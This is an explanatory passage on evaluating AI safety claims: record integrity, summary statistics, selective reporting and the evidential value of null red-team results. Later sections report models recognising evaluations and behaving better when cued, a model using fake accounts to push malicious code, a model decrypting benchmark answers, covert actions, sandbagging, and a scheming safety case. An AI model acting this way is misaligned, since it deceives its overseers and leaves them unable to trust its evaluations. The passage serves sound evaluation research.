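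Repeated runs need their own entries too, because there can be more of them than a reader would guess. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on speeding up programs, scored 768 runs of its eight main agents and accounts for another 414 that it left out. These included 215 failures of the model providers' interfaces, 108 cancellations and 65 valid runs that were not among the three most recent for their task. Using the most recent runs is safe only if nobody ordered a further run because of a bad score. According to the paper, the timing of replacement runs depended on gaps in coverage and on whether the interfaces were working.

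*Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) lists each repeated run beside the one it replaced and reports how its exclusions changed the results. An audit found that 11% of the simulated user's decisions in these tests were wrong. The researchers excluded a run for such an error only if the error could have changed the result on a criterion the run had failed, so runs that passed everything stayed in. Without these exclusions, no agent's rate would have moved by more than 0.8 percentage points. A shift of 0.8 points hardly affects a comparison of shopping assistants, but it is eight times a limit of one in 1,000.

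### Principles from drug manufacturing

Drug manufacturers have faced the same temptations for longer, because a failed test can cost them a whole batch. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out its expectations in *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018). Its five principles, known as ALCOA, carry over to tests of learned components:

- **Attributable.** The record identifies who ran the test or changed an entry, which a shared login makes impossible.
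- **Legible.** People can still read and interpret the data later. The FDA's example is the number 23, which is meaningless without a unit such as milligrams.
- **Contemporaneous.** The system saves each result as it arises, not at the end of a batch, when someone could leave out the bad ones.
- **Original.** The company keeps the first record or a true copy. A printed graph cannot replace a data file that an analyst can reprocess, just as a table of scores cannot replace the detector's outputs.
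- **Accurate.** The data are correct, and a second person reviews them.

The FDA also requires complete records. A company may set aside a result only with a documented scientific justification, and it must keep the original result on file with the investigation. Laboratories must record and explain aborted runs. Some companies have run real samples during "test" or "prep" runs and started the official test only once they knew the result, which the FDA calls "testing into compliance". A developer does the same thing by unofficially running a detector on the verification data before the official test.

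Two of the FDA's recommendations require little technology. Laboratories can issue numbered blank forms and account for every number afterwards, so that a missing form is noticeable. The administrator who can alter files should also not be responsible for their content. In a testing team, the detector's developers should not be able to delete its test results.

### Manifests, hashes and a second record

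Software can enforce some of these rules. Liang and colleagues gave each run a manifest, a file that lists the task, model, method, resource limits and results. It also contains hashes of the prompt, the scoring tests and the program the model wrote. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file that changes if the file changes even slightly. Ordinary analysis software would calculate an average from whatever files it found, but their program stops if a planned run is missing, the model is not the expected one, a hash has changed or the number of runs is wrong.

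A hash protects a file only if nobody can replace the file and the hash together. In an append-only log, each new entry contains a hash of the one before, so changing an old entry would change every later hash. Anyone with a copy of the latest hash can detect the change. Website security certificates already rely on similar public logs. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design in which checking a log of 80 million events takes a proof of only 3 kilobytes. But if the developer runs the log and holds the only copy, the developer can rebuild the whole chain. As *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, such a log still requires trust in whoever operates it. A second party should therefore hold the latest hash, and preferably a copy of the record.

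Even then, the log proves only that nobody changed the entries after they were written. In an experiment in *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a harness wrote false records of 28 runs, leaving out a model's reply in half of them and inventing a sentence in the other half. All 28 records passed the hash-chain check. Records can also lose content without any intent to deceive. In 19 of 28 runs in one set, SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejected some of the models' replies and saved neither the replies nor the rejections, although the saved records looked complete.

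Careful reading is an unreliable way to find such gaps. One AI reader recognised 49% of the records that Dai and colleagues had altered and wrongly suspected 5% of the unaltered ones. Another recognised 85% but suspected 42% of the unaltered ones. Comparing records with a second log worked far better. The researchers' test environment kept its own log of everything that passed between model and harness. On one set of runs, checking the records against this log revealed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

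Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, prove that if a developer could leave a violation out of its own log without changing any independent record, no sound rule can confirm from those records that there were no violations. But one authentic failure can refute a claim of no failures even if the rest of the log is missing. For road tests, the car's location data and a map could serve as the independent record. If the car drove past 3,020 stop signs and the log contains 3,000 approaches, the 20 missing approaches need an explanation.

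None of these safeguards shows that the test itself was sound. A hash can show that the labels haven't changed, but not that they were correct. Even a perfect log of Anthropic's misconfigured hacking exercises would have accurately recorded tests in the wrong environment. But a good record contains the information someone can use to discover the mistake later.

### The cost of keeping everything

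Uncompressed high-definition video at ten frames a second takes up about 62 megabytes a second. The 15,000 miles of driving needed to collect 2,995 approaches would take 500 hours at 30 miles an hour and produce about 110 terabytes. If the car keeps only the last 20 seconds of video before each sign, the total falls to 3.7 terabytes.

Such savings are safe only if the choice of what to keep does not depend on the component under test. A car that saves video only when its detector reports a stop sign will discard the video of signs the detector missed. The trigger has to come from another source, such as map data.

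Testers can also keep a short entry for every test but the full input only for failures and a random sample of passes. Reviewers can then check the sample for failures that the scorer overlooked. If they find none in 299 passes, they can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of all passes are overlooked failures. When the limit on the failure rate is one in 1,000, overlooked failures in just 0.1% of passes would reach that limit, and showing that the share is no higher than 0.1% takes a sample of 2,995 passes. A minimum test for that limit has no more passes than that, so testers would need to keep the full input for every test.

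Full records also contain faces, number plates and private conversations. Zhao and colleagues recommend that a second party's record contain only the fields needed to decide the claim, with limits on who may see them and for how long. Replacing an input with its hash saves space and protects privacy. *JudgeArena* (2026), a tool for evaluations with AI judges, stores hashes of the judge's prompts so users can check whether two runs used the same ones. But nobody can recover an input from its hash, so testers who delete the original can never rescore it. For test data, a custodian outside the development team can keep the originals, which also prevents leakage through the record.

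The EU's AI Act will soon require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Zhao and colleagues give the starting dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. But the act does not specify which records would settle a particular claim, so a developer could comply and still be unable to tell whether a failure was a miss or a false alarm.

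Losing records is expensive too. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the evaluations in their collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, excluding the more expensive tests of agents. A road test cannot be repeated exactly, because the traffic, light and weather will be different.

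## How summaries and reports hide failures

The people who decide whether to release a component seldom read a record of thousands of tests. They read a summary, often a single figure, and whoever calculates that figure discards most of the record. Suppose testers run each of two versions of the stop-sign detector on 100,000 independent approaches drawn from its conditions of use:

| Condition | Approaches | Misses, version 7 | Misses, version 8 |
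|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 99,000 | 80 | 40 |
| Fog | 1,000 | 20 | 40 |
| All | 100,000 | 100 | 80 |
| Accuracy | | 99.90% | 99.92% |

Overall accuracy has risen from version 7 to version 8, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate has fallen from 0.118% to 0.096%, which brings it within the limit of one miss in 1,000. But in fog, version 8 misses one sign in 25, twice the rate of version 7. If the two versions were equally good in fog, a difference this large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

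Only 1% of the approaches are in fog, so doubling the miss rate there from 2% to 4% adds 0.02 percentage points to the overall rate. The improvement in clear weather subtracts 0.04 points, which more than offsets the increase. Other summary measures can also fail to reflect a change in conditions, as AUROC did in Patel and Jung's rain scenes.

### Subgroups that nobody labelled

Anyone with the full record could find the problem in fog, because the testers labelled each approach by weather. Other failures occur in groups that nobody labelled. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, 2019) reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important groups of patients that the labels did not distinguish.

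Suppose 80% of the X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show a drain already inserted to treat it. A classifier recognises 95% of these X-rays but only 75% of the rest. Overall, it recognises 91%, although it does worse on the untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured such effects by adding the missing labels, by auditing errors and by using algorithms to look for groups. Each approach has limits. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically relevant failures do not always match the patient and image data that developers have, because some depend on artefacts from a particular site. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that detectors of unusual inputs can miss subtle differences in how a machine took an image, even when these make the classifier perform worse. Grouping images by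 the network's internal representation may also miss these differences, because training teaches the network to ignore them.

A group found by searching through errors needs new tests before anyone states its failure rate, because the search favours groups that did badly by chance. If a detector's true miss rate is 2% in each of twenty conditions, with 100 tests per condition, the worst condition will show about five misses on average, or 5%.

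### Twenty conditions and twenty claims

Reporting every condition separately would have exposed the problem in fog, but it leaves few tests for each. A detector that passes 3,000 approaches has an upper bound of 0.1% on its failure rate. If the approaches are spread evenly over twenty conditions, each condition has 150 and its bound is 2%.

Making a separate claim for each condition also gives the testers more chances to be wrong, just as testing several candidates does. If the detector's failure rate is exactly at the limit in all twenty conditions, each condition has about a 5% chance of passing at 95% confidence. The testers would then make one false claim on average, with a 64% chance of making at least one.

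As before, the testers divide the 5% among the twenty claims. For a limit of 1%, each condition needs 597 tests without a failure, or 11,940 in total. If only 150 tests per condition are available, the bound on each condition's failure rate rises from 2.0% to 3.9%.

Holm's method gives the same protection with fewer tests. It ranks the conditions by the strength of their evidence and limits the error probability to 5% ÷ 20 for the strongest, 5% ÷ 19 for the next, and so on up to the full 5% for the weakest. It stops at the first condition whose evidence does not meet its limit. If no test fails, about 10,200 tests in total are enough, provided that the testers give each condition the number that its limit requires.

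Partial pooling is a compromise between one overall estimate and twenty separate ones. It moves each condition's estimate towards the overall failure rate, and moves it furthest where there are few tests:

pooled estimate = (failures in the condition + m × overall rate) ÷ (tests in the condition + m)

Analysts estimate m from the data, and it is larger the more the conditions resemble each other. Three failures in 50 tests and 60 failures in 1,000 tests both give a raw rate of 6%, but with an overall rate of 1% and m = 100, the pooled estimates are 2.7% and 5.5%. Herd and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each situation, which is the same formula with m = 2 and an assumed overall rate of 50%.

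Pooling reduces false alarms from small samples, but it can make a dangerous condition look safer because it is rare. The three failures in 50 tests may reflect a true rate of 6%. Pooled estimates are useful for deciding where to test next, but a claim that the component is safe in a rare condition should be based on tests in that condition, unless there is good evidence that the component behaves the same way there as elsewhere.

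### Accuracy on a benchmark and beyond it

For language models, Keller and colleagues use a statistical model that pools information in a similar way. They first separate benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider set of questions the benchmark represents. Evaluators often report the two as one quantity.

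Suppose a language model answers 180 of 200 questions correctly and would give the same answers every time. Its accuracy on those questions (benchmark accuracy) is exactly 90%, but its accuracy on questions of that kind in general (generalized accuracy) has a 95% interval of about 86% to 94%, because another 200 questions might have been easier or harder. NIST points out that two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

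Keller and colleagues' method is a generalized linear mixed model, a type of multilevel model. In a simple version, each language model has a capability and each question a difficulty, and

log-odds of a correct answer = capability − difficulty

The analysis treats question difficulties as random draws from a wider population of questions. A language model with capability 2 has an 88% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 62% chance for a question of difficulty 1.5. Because many models answer the same questions, their combined results show how hard each question is.

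The method was applied to 22 language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (exam questions in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simpler methods, but with narrower intervals. It also showed that chemistry questions were particularly hard for the models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels were a poor guide to which questions were hard for the models.

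The same average score can hide different patterns of failure. A set of the models scored about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with questions about small tables and one about whether an argument is logically valid. On the table task, results varied more between questions, but the models were fairly consistent on each question. On the logic task, they were more likely to get the same question right in one run and wrong in another.

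Of the two quantities, generalized accuracy is closer to what a safety case needs, but it covers only questions like those in the benchmark. If users ask other kinds of questions, even a perfect estimate of it does not give the failure rate in use.

### Agents with the same score

NIST is also preparing guidance, AI 800-2, on running and reporting automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The guidance appears to still be a draft. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), still cited the January version in July, and NIST's news list showed no final version in early December.

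Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports the guidance but argues that it should cover reliability as well as accuracy. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that always fails the same 30% of tasks from one that has a 70% chance of success on every task, because both succeed in 70% of their attempts. Users of the first agent can stop giving it the tasks it fails, but the second has only a 17% chance of completing a given task five times in a row.

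Accuracy also counts an answer in the wrong format the same as a deleted database. The comment therefore recommends reporting the worst outcomes and how severe the failures were. Its evidence comes from over 500 benchmark runs with 14 models. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, transcripts showed that wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation, which the final scores did not reveal.

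Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. The Princeton researchers call their findings preliminary, and newer models may behave differently. Even so, a developer has to measure reliability directly before claiming that an update improves it.

### Selective reporting

All the summaries so far included every result. People can also make a component look safer by choosing what to include, without stating anything false:

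- **Reporting the best of several runs.** A chatbot that answers each prompt harmfully 10% of the time gives about 50 harmful answers to 500 prompts. The best of five runs will have about 42, so the reported rate is 8.4%.
- **Dropping a test suite.** Four suites of 1,000 prompts produce 2, 3, 4 and 41 harmful answers, a rate of 1.25%. Without the last suite, the rate is 0.3%.
- **Changing a threshold.** A detector has to report signs at least 50 metres away, and it reports 30 of 3,000 signs at between 45 and 50 metres. If the testers change the requirement to 45 metres, these 30 failures disappear.
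- **Leaving out the denominator.** "No harmful answers" could refer to 20 prompts, which give an upper bound of 14%, or to 20,000, which give 0.015%.

Nobody can tell from published scores alone how common these practices are. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) collected the scores developers had reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. The scores covered only 10.3% of the possible combinations, or about 15 benchmarks per configuration. Many gaps have innocent explanations, such as a benchmark that did not exist when the model came out. But a reader cannot tell whether the developer never ran a missing test or ran it and chose not to publish the result.

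*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the public data lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, results came from only one party. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Differences in setup may explain many of these gaps, but the missing settings make that hard to check.

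None of the entries linked to a plan registered before the test, so readers could not tell from the entries whether anyone had dropped a test suite or changed a threshold. Some of the missing information may exist in documents outside the collection.

Reuel and colleagues also show how a short label can mislead. A reported GPT-5 score of 0.994 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, was actually for a smaller version, MATH-500, as run by one outside evaluator. They propose stating the exact benchmark, subset and metric with every published score.

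Evaluators sometimes have good reasons to change a test after seeing early results, for instance when a scoring rule does not fit the answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises them to document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. If the results will be used to support a safety claim, evaluators should then run the revised test on new data.

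### Supported, refuted, unresolved or not applicable

A summary with only "pass" and "fail" has no place for a claim that nobody has tested enough. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy AI systems, gives every important claim one of four statuses:

- **Supported within bounds:** the evidence is adequate for the stated versions, conditions and period. For a failure rate, the upper bound is no higher than a limit fixed before the test.
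- **Refuted:** the evidence shows a violation of a requirement.
- **Unresolved:** the evidence is insufficient, for example because there are too few tests or they do not cover the right conditions.
- **Not applicable:** someone has documented a reason, open to review, why the claim does not apply.

The report might look like this for version 8 of the detector, with a failure-rate limit of 1% in every condition and some separate tests in snow. The claim that a failure rate is within the limit counts here as refuted if the rate's lower bound is above the limit.

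| Condition | Misses | 95% bound | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 40 of 99,000 | At most 0.05% | Supported |
| Fog | 40 of 1,000 | At least 3.0% | Refuted |
| Snow | 0 of 120 | At most 2.5% | Unresolved |
| Unpaved roads | No tests | None | Not applicable: the car cannot enter them |

The statuses stay the same if the testers correct for making three claims. The detector had no misses in 120 snow tests, but that is too few tests to show that its failure rate in snow is below 1%. A table of raw failure rates would still make snow look like the detector's best condition.

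Srivastava does not count an unresolved claim as safe, and a system cannot receive full approval while a claim about severe or irreversible harm is unresolved. In an invented example, a customer-service agent can pay refunds, and a separate check on the server is meant to block any that are too large. The limit on the check's failure rate is 10%. None of 25 attempts to force an excessive refund succeeds, but the upper end of the two-sided 95% interval for the failure rate is 13.7%, so the claim is unresolved. The developers then add an independent control, and none of 60 new attempts succeeds. The upper end falls to 6.0%, so the claim is supported.

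The agent still gets only a 30-day trial on 5% of customer requests. Another claim, that no unauthorised refund is ever completed, remains unresolved because there is no evidence from realistic operation. Evidence can also become outdated. After a major change to the language model, the claim about excessive refunds returns to "unresolved" until someone repeats the tests.

Srivastava says nobody has yet tested whether the method improves decisions. But its four statuses are better than a bare pass or fail, because a reader can see which claims lack evidence.

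### What a report must state

A reader should be able to recompute the bound rather than take it on trust. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a reporting standard for language models in software engineering, requires a confidence interval and its confidence level for every main result. It also asks for the exact model version and the test date, since a provider can change a model without changing its name. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) recommends stating the intended claim, the data version, the scoring method, the sample, the unit of analysis and the conditions under which the result applies.

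For a claim about a failure rate, a report should state at least:

- the claim, the limit and the date on which the testers fixed it;
- the version and settings of the component, and the dates of the tests;
- the conditions of use and how the testers selected the tests, with any weights;
- the independent unit, and how many units they planned, completed, excluded and repeated;
- the number of failures of each type in each condition, beside the number of tests;
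- how the scorer works, and its error rates on checked results;
- the confidence level, whether the bound is one-sided, and the formula;
- the stopping rule, and how many versions and claims the testers tried.

A report can give readers what they need to check a result in one short paragraph. For example, it might state that version 8.1 completed 3,000 of 3,005 planned drives, each with one approach to a stop sign, and missed no signs. The testers excluded the other five drives because of power cuts. They had set the limit on the miss rate at 0.1% beforehand, tested only this version, and calculated a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.0998%. A reader can check this bound with the zero-failure formula. A reader who distrusts the exclusions can count all five as misses, which raises the bound to 0.35%. If the scorer detects only 80% of misses, the bound for the completed drives becomes 0.125%,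 which is also over the limit.

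## What a search for failures shows when it finds none

The zero-failure formula applies to tests drawn at random from the conditions of use, but many safety tests are searches for failures. In red teaming, people or programs play the attacker and try to make a component fail, for instance by rewording a harmful request until a chatbot answers it. Testers of a stop-sign detector do much the same when they try low sun, stickers and overhanging branches until it misses a sign.

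A search usually finds more failures per test than a random sample, so it is the better way to find faults that need repair. But the share of its tests that fail doesn't estimate the failure rate on the road. Suppose testers pick 200 approaches that they expect to be difficult, and the detector misses the sign on 30 of them. That 15% depends on how well the testers guessed. They can't correct it by weighting, as they could for a test set with too much rain, because nobody knows how often drivers meet the situations that testers think up.

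Public sets of harmful prompts also differ from what people ask chatbots. Kaur compared two such sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The prompts in the sets resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The benchmark prompts may be closer to what attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to test this against.

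### Kaur's evidence ratio

One confirmed failure proves that a component can fail in that way. A null result, a set of tests in which testers found no failure, proves nothing so definite. Its value depends on how surprising it would be if the component were unsafe. Kaur expresses this as a ratio:

evidence ratio = (chance of a null result if the model is unsafe) ÷ (chance of a null result if the model is safe)

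An analyst multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 cuts them to a tenth. If q₁ is the chance that one test makes an unsafe model fail, and q₀ is the same chance for a safe model, then n independent tests without a failure give

evidence ratio = ((1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀))^n

Kaur applies this to the 520 prompts of AdvBench and calls a model safe if it gives harmful answers half as often as the unsafe one, since a halved rate is the improvement that safety reports most often claim:

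| Unsafe rate | Safe rate | Null result if unsafe | Null result if safe | Evidence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.5% | 7.4% | 0.07 |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 59% | 77% | 0.77 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 95% | 97% | 0.97 |

Someone who starts out thinking the two possibilities are equally likely should, after a null result, put the probability of the unsafe one at 7% in the top row and 44% in the middle row. The middle row is the earlier example of an update that halves a rate of 0.001. The prompts and the result are the same in both rows, but they provide almost no evidence in the middle one.

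In the top row, even one harmful answer would be evidence for the safe model, by a factor of about seven, because the unsafe model would give about five harmful answers on average and the safe one between two and three. At the rates in the middle row, one harmful answer would be evidence for the unsafe model, by a factor of about 1.5.

The maximum acceptable ratio depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Kaur's rule then sets the maximum at 0.01. Reaching that ratio takes 915 prompts without a harmful answer if the unsafe rate is 0.01, and 9,204 if it is 0.001.

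The calculation assumes independent tests, but attack prompts often come in families built from one template. With ten prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the 520 prompts provide about as much evidence as 274 independent ones, and the ratio in the top row rises from 0.07 to roughly 0.25. The calculation also assumes that the analyst knows both rates. If a safe model is defined as one that never gives a harmful answer, the ratio in the middle row falls from 0.77 to 0.59 with the same test results. An evidence ratio therefore means little unless the report states which two possibilities it compares.

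### Why a high success rate is not enough

The formula also covers skilled attackers who adapt to each answer. Red teams usually report their attack success rate, the share of attempts in which they got a harmful answer. Kaur uses invented figures to show why this number alone cannot give the value of a null result:

| Success on an unsafe model | Success on a safe model | Ratio after one failed campaign | Ratio after five |
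|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 0.00002 |
| 90% | 85% | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 1 |

All three procedures are equally good at breaking unsafe models. The first rarely breaks safe ones, so a single campaign that fails to break a model is as strong evidence of safety as passing about 4,400 AdvBench-style prompts, at an unsafe rate of 0.001. The last breaks safe and unsafe models equally often, so when it fails, the testers were unlucky and have learned nothing about the model.

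Each row counts whole campaigns because the attempts within a campaign depend on each other. An expert who sends 100 prompts, basing each on the previous answer, has run one test. A second test requires starting again with a different operator or random seed, without sharing notes between the two. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the formula in their own favour by counting the prompts within a campaign as separate tests.

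Real red teams may be close to the last row when they ask only whether a model can be broken at all. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, every system remained vulnerable to some form of bypass, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Since testers eventually succeeded against every system, it was the time they took that distinguished the better-protected systems from the others. The time the institute's testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, an increase of about 40-fold.

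### Measuring skill and effort

Testing time is a useful measure only if the testers are competent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the company found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. To weigh this result, a reader needs to know how often the same search would find such a jailbreak in a model that had one.

Testers can measure how likely their search is to find a fault by planting one and searching for it. Kaur calls for a positive control, in which testers run the same procedure on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur writes that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish how often their testers found the ability in them.

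Suppose ten separate teams search a model with a planted fault and nine of them find it. The best estimate of q₁ is 90%, but with only ten teams the 95% lower bound is 61%. If reviewers confirm every finding, no team can find the fault in a model that lacks it, so q₀ is zero. A failed campaign on the real model then has an evidence ratio of 0.10 using the best estimate of q₁, or a more cautious 0.39 using the lower bound. Three failed campaigns by independent teams reduce the cautious ratio to 0.06.

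The calculation can also include hours of effort. If teams take four hours on average to find the planted fault, and their chance of finding it is the same in each hour until they do, a 12-hour search misses it about 5% of the time. But people try their best ideas first, so the last hours of a search usually achieve less than the first ones. A 12-hour search that only repeats the attacks from its first three hours provides little more evidence than a three-hour search.

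The measured success rate is too high if the planted fault is easier to find than a real one, as with failures planted to check a scorer. The success rate for safe models, q₀, is harder to measure than q₁ when "safe" means an acceptable rate of harm, because testers then need a reference model whose rate of harm they already know. Kaur recommends using an upper bound on q₀ when there is no good estimate, which can make the null result look like weaker evidence than it is.

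### Models that recognise a test

A planted fault gives the wrong success rate for the search if the reference model behaves naturally while the real model recognises the test and behaves better than usual. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model acts as its developers intend. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic found that the model voiced such suspicions more often than Anthropic's other recent models, and said that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

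A model can consider that a situation may be a test without acting on that thought. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a measure from Anthropic's audits that comes closer to showing when a model does act on it. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined each transcript, and a judge scored whether the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. It did so in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much. Without this, a reader can't tell how far to discount the good results.

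One way to check whether a model behaves differently when told it is being tested is to change only that cue. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat, and it took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line reduced the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

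If the model cheated in 7% of runs, it would get through 20 runs without cheating 23% of the time. At 34%, it would do so about once in 4,000 attempts. A tester who accidentally revealed the test could therefore find no cheating in a model that cheats in a third of runs without the cue. peralice calls the work tentative, and the figures come from one artificial environment. The added line may also have worked partly as a reminder to behave well. The 34% figure also doesn't measure the rate in real use, since the model may have suspected a test even without the line.

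A model may behave differently when it suspects a test. Testers can bound the effect on their results by discarding every run in which the model voiced that suspicion. Suppose a model passes 1,000 independent runs but writes in 960 of them that it might be in a test. All 1,000 runs give an upper bound of 0.3% on its failure rate, while the remaining 40 give 7.2%. Discarding the 960 is too strict if the model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test. It may also be too lenient, because a model can recognise a test without saying so in writing.

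The same reasoning applies to an experiment on OpenAI's o4-mini, summarised in the research digest *AI safety at the frontier*. Training against covert behaviour reduced the model's rate of covert actions from 8.7% to 0.3%, but the model also voiced awareness of being tested in 5.5% of cases, up from 0.9%. Even if it would have acted covertly in all of those cases outside a test, its rate would be at most 5.8%. Voiced awareness therefore cannot explain the whole improvement, although unvoiced awareness might explain the rest.

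In the July 2026 incident at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get a real developer to accept malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have recognised the evaluation. Both explanations predict fewer bad actions, so more counting will not show which is right.

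When a model recognises that it is being tested, this weakens evidence from failures much less than evidence from their absence. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the incident in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A model that behaves badly because it wrongly believes nothing is real can make the same mistake after release.

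A model can score higher on a test of ability if it recognises the test. BrowseComp measures how well models find obscure information on the web, and Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers. Testers therefore have to consider whether recognition would raise or lower a particular result. In a search for dangerous abilities, the concern is a lower score, because a model that deliberately does badly looks harmless.

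### One cause behind every result

More tests are the usual remedy for weak evidence, but they stop helping when one cause can hide all the failures at once. Let h be the probability that an unsafe model recognises every test in a series and behaves well throughout. The chance that it produces a null result is then

h + (1 − h) × (1 − q₁)^n

Suppose the unsafe model fails 1% of tests when it does not recognise them, and the safe model never fails. The table compares the evidence ratio for h = 0 and h = 10%:

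| Tests without a failure | Ratio if the model never recognises them | Ratio if h is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| 299 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.10 |

No number of tests brings the ratio below 0.10, so an analyst who starts with even odds can never get the probability that the model is unsafe below 9%. The first thousand tests provide nearly all of the evidence. Kaur generalizes this with a theorem from information theory. If a model adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is under test, all the results together can provide no more information about its safety than knowing that strategy would.

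Causes that are not strategic produce the same ceiling, such as a scorer that cannot recognise a certain kind of harm or a red team whose members all learned the same attacks. The only way past the ceiling is to lower h, using evidence that would come out differently if the shared cause were at work. peralice's comparison with and without a cue is one example. Rewording the same scenarios and running them again doesn't help if the model would recognise the new versions too. UK AISI says that its own sabotage tests covered a limited number of scenarios and that the models may have known they were being evaluated.

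### A safety case built on failed attempts

Google DeepMind's safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro rests largely on null results of this kind. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. According to the safety case, a model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm this way. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed tests of both abilities.

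*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) applies Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method to that safety case. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the opposite bias in people who write their own safety case. They held the case to the standards for a deployment decision, although they could not establish whether Google DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as research.

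The tests covered less than their number suggested. Nine of the 11 situational awareness tests were variations of one problem, in which the model had to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers therefore counted about three distinct tests. Nearly all the tests ran within a single session, so they could not detect awareness that builds up through memory or repeated use. The reviewers thought that only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported the claim. One of the others depended more on persuasion than on stealth, and another more on planning, so a model could fail them for reasons unrelated to stealth.

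The reviewers judged the strength of the evidence using the same comparison as Kaur's ratio, but they declined to publish numbers because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. They found moderate support for the narrow claims that the model does not reliably show these abilities on these tasks. They found only weak support for the claims that matter, that the model lacks these abilities in deployment, where it may have tools, memory and other software that the tests left out.

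The reviewers' broadest objection is that the case relies almost entirely on observed behaviour. A model that does not act on its situation may be unaware of it, or may be aware and choose not to act, and behaviour alone cannot show which. A model with the awareness being tested for could also fail the tests on purpose. All 16 tests share this weakness. They want other kinds of evidence as well, such as formal analysis, operating experience and checks on the development process.

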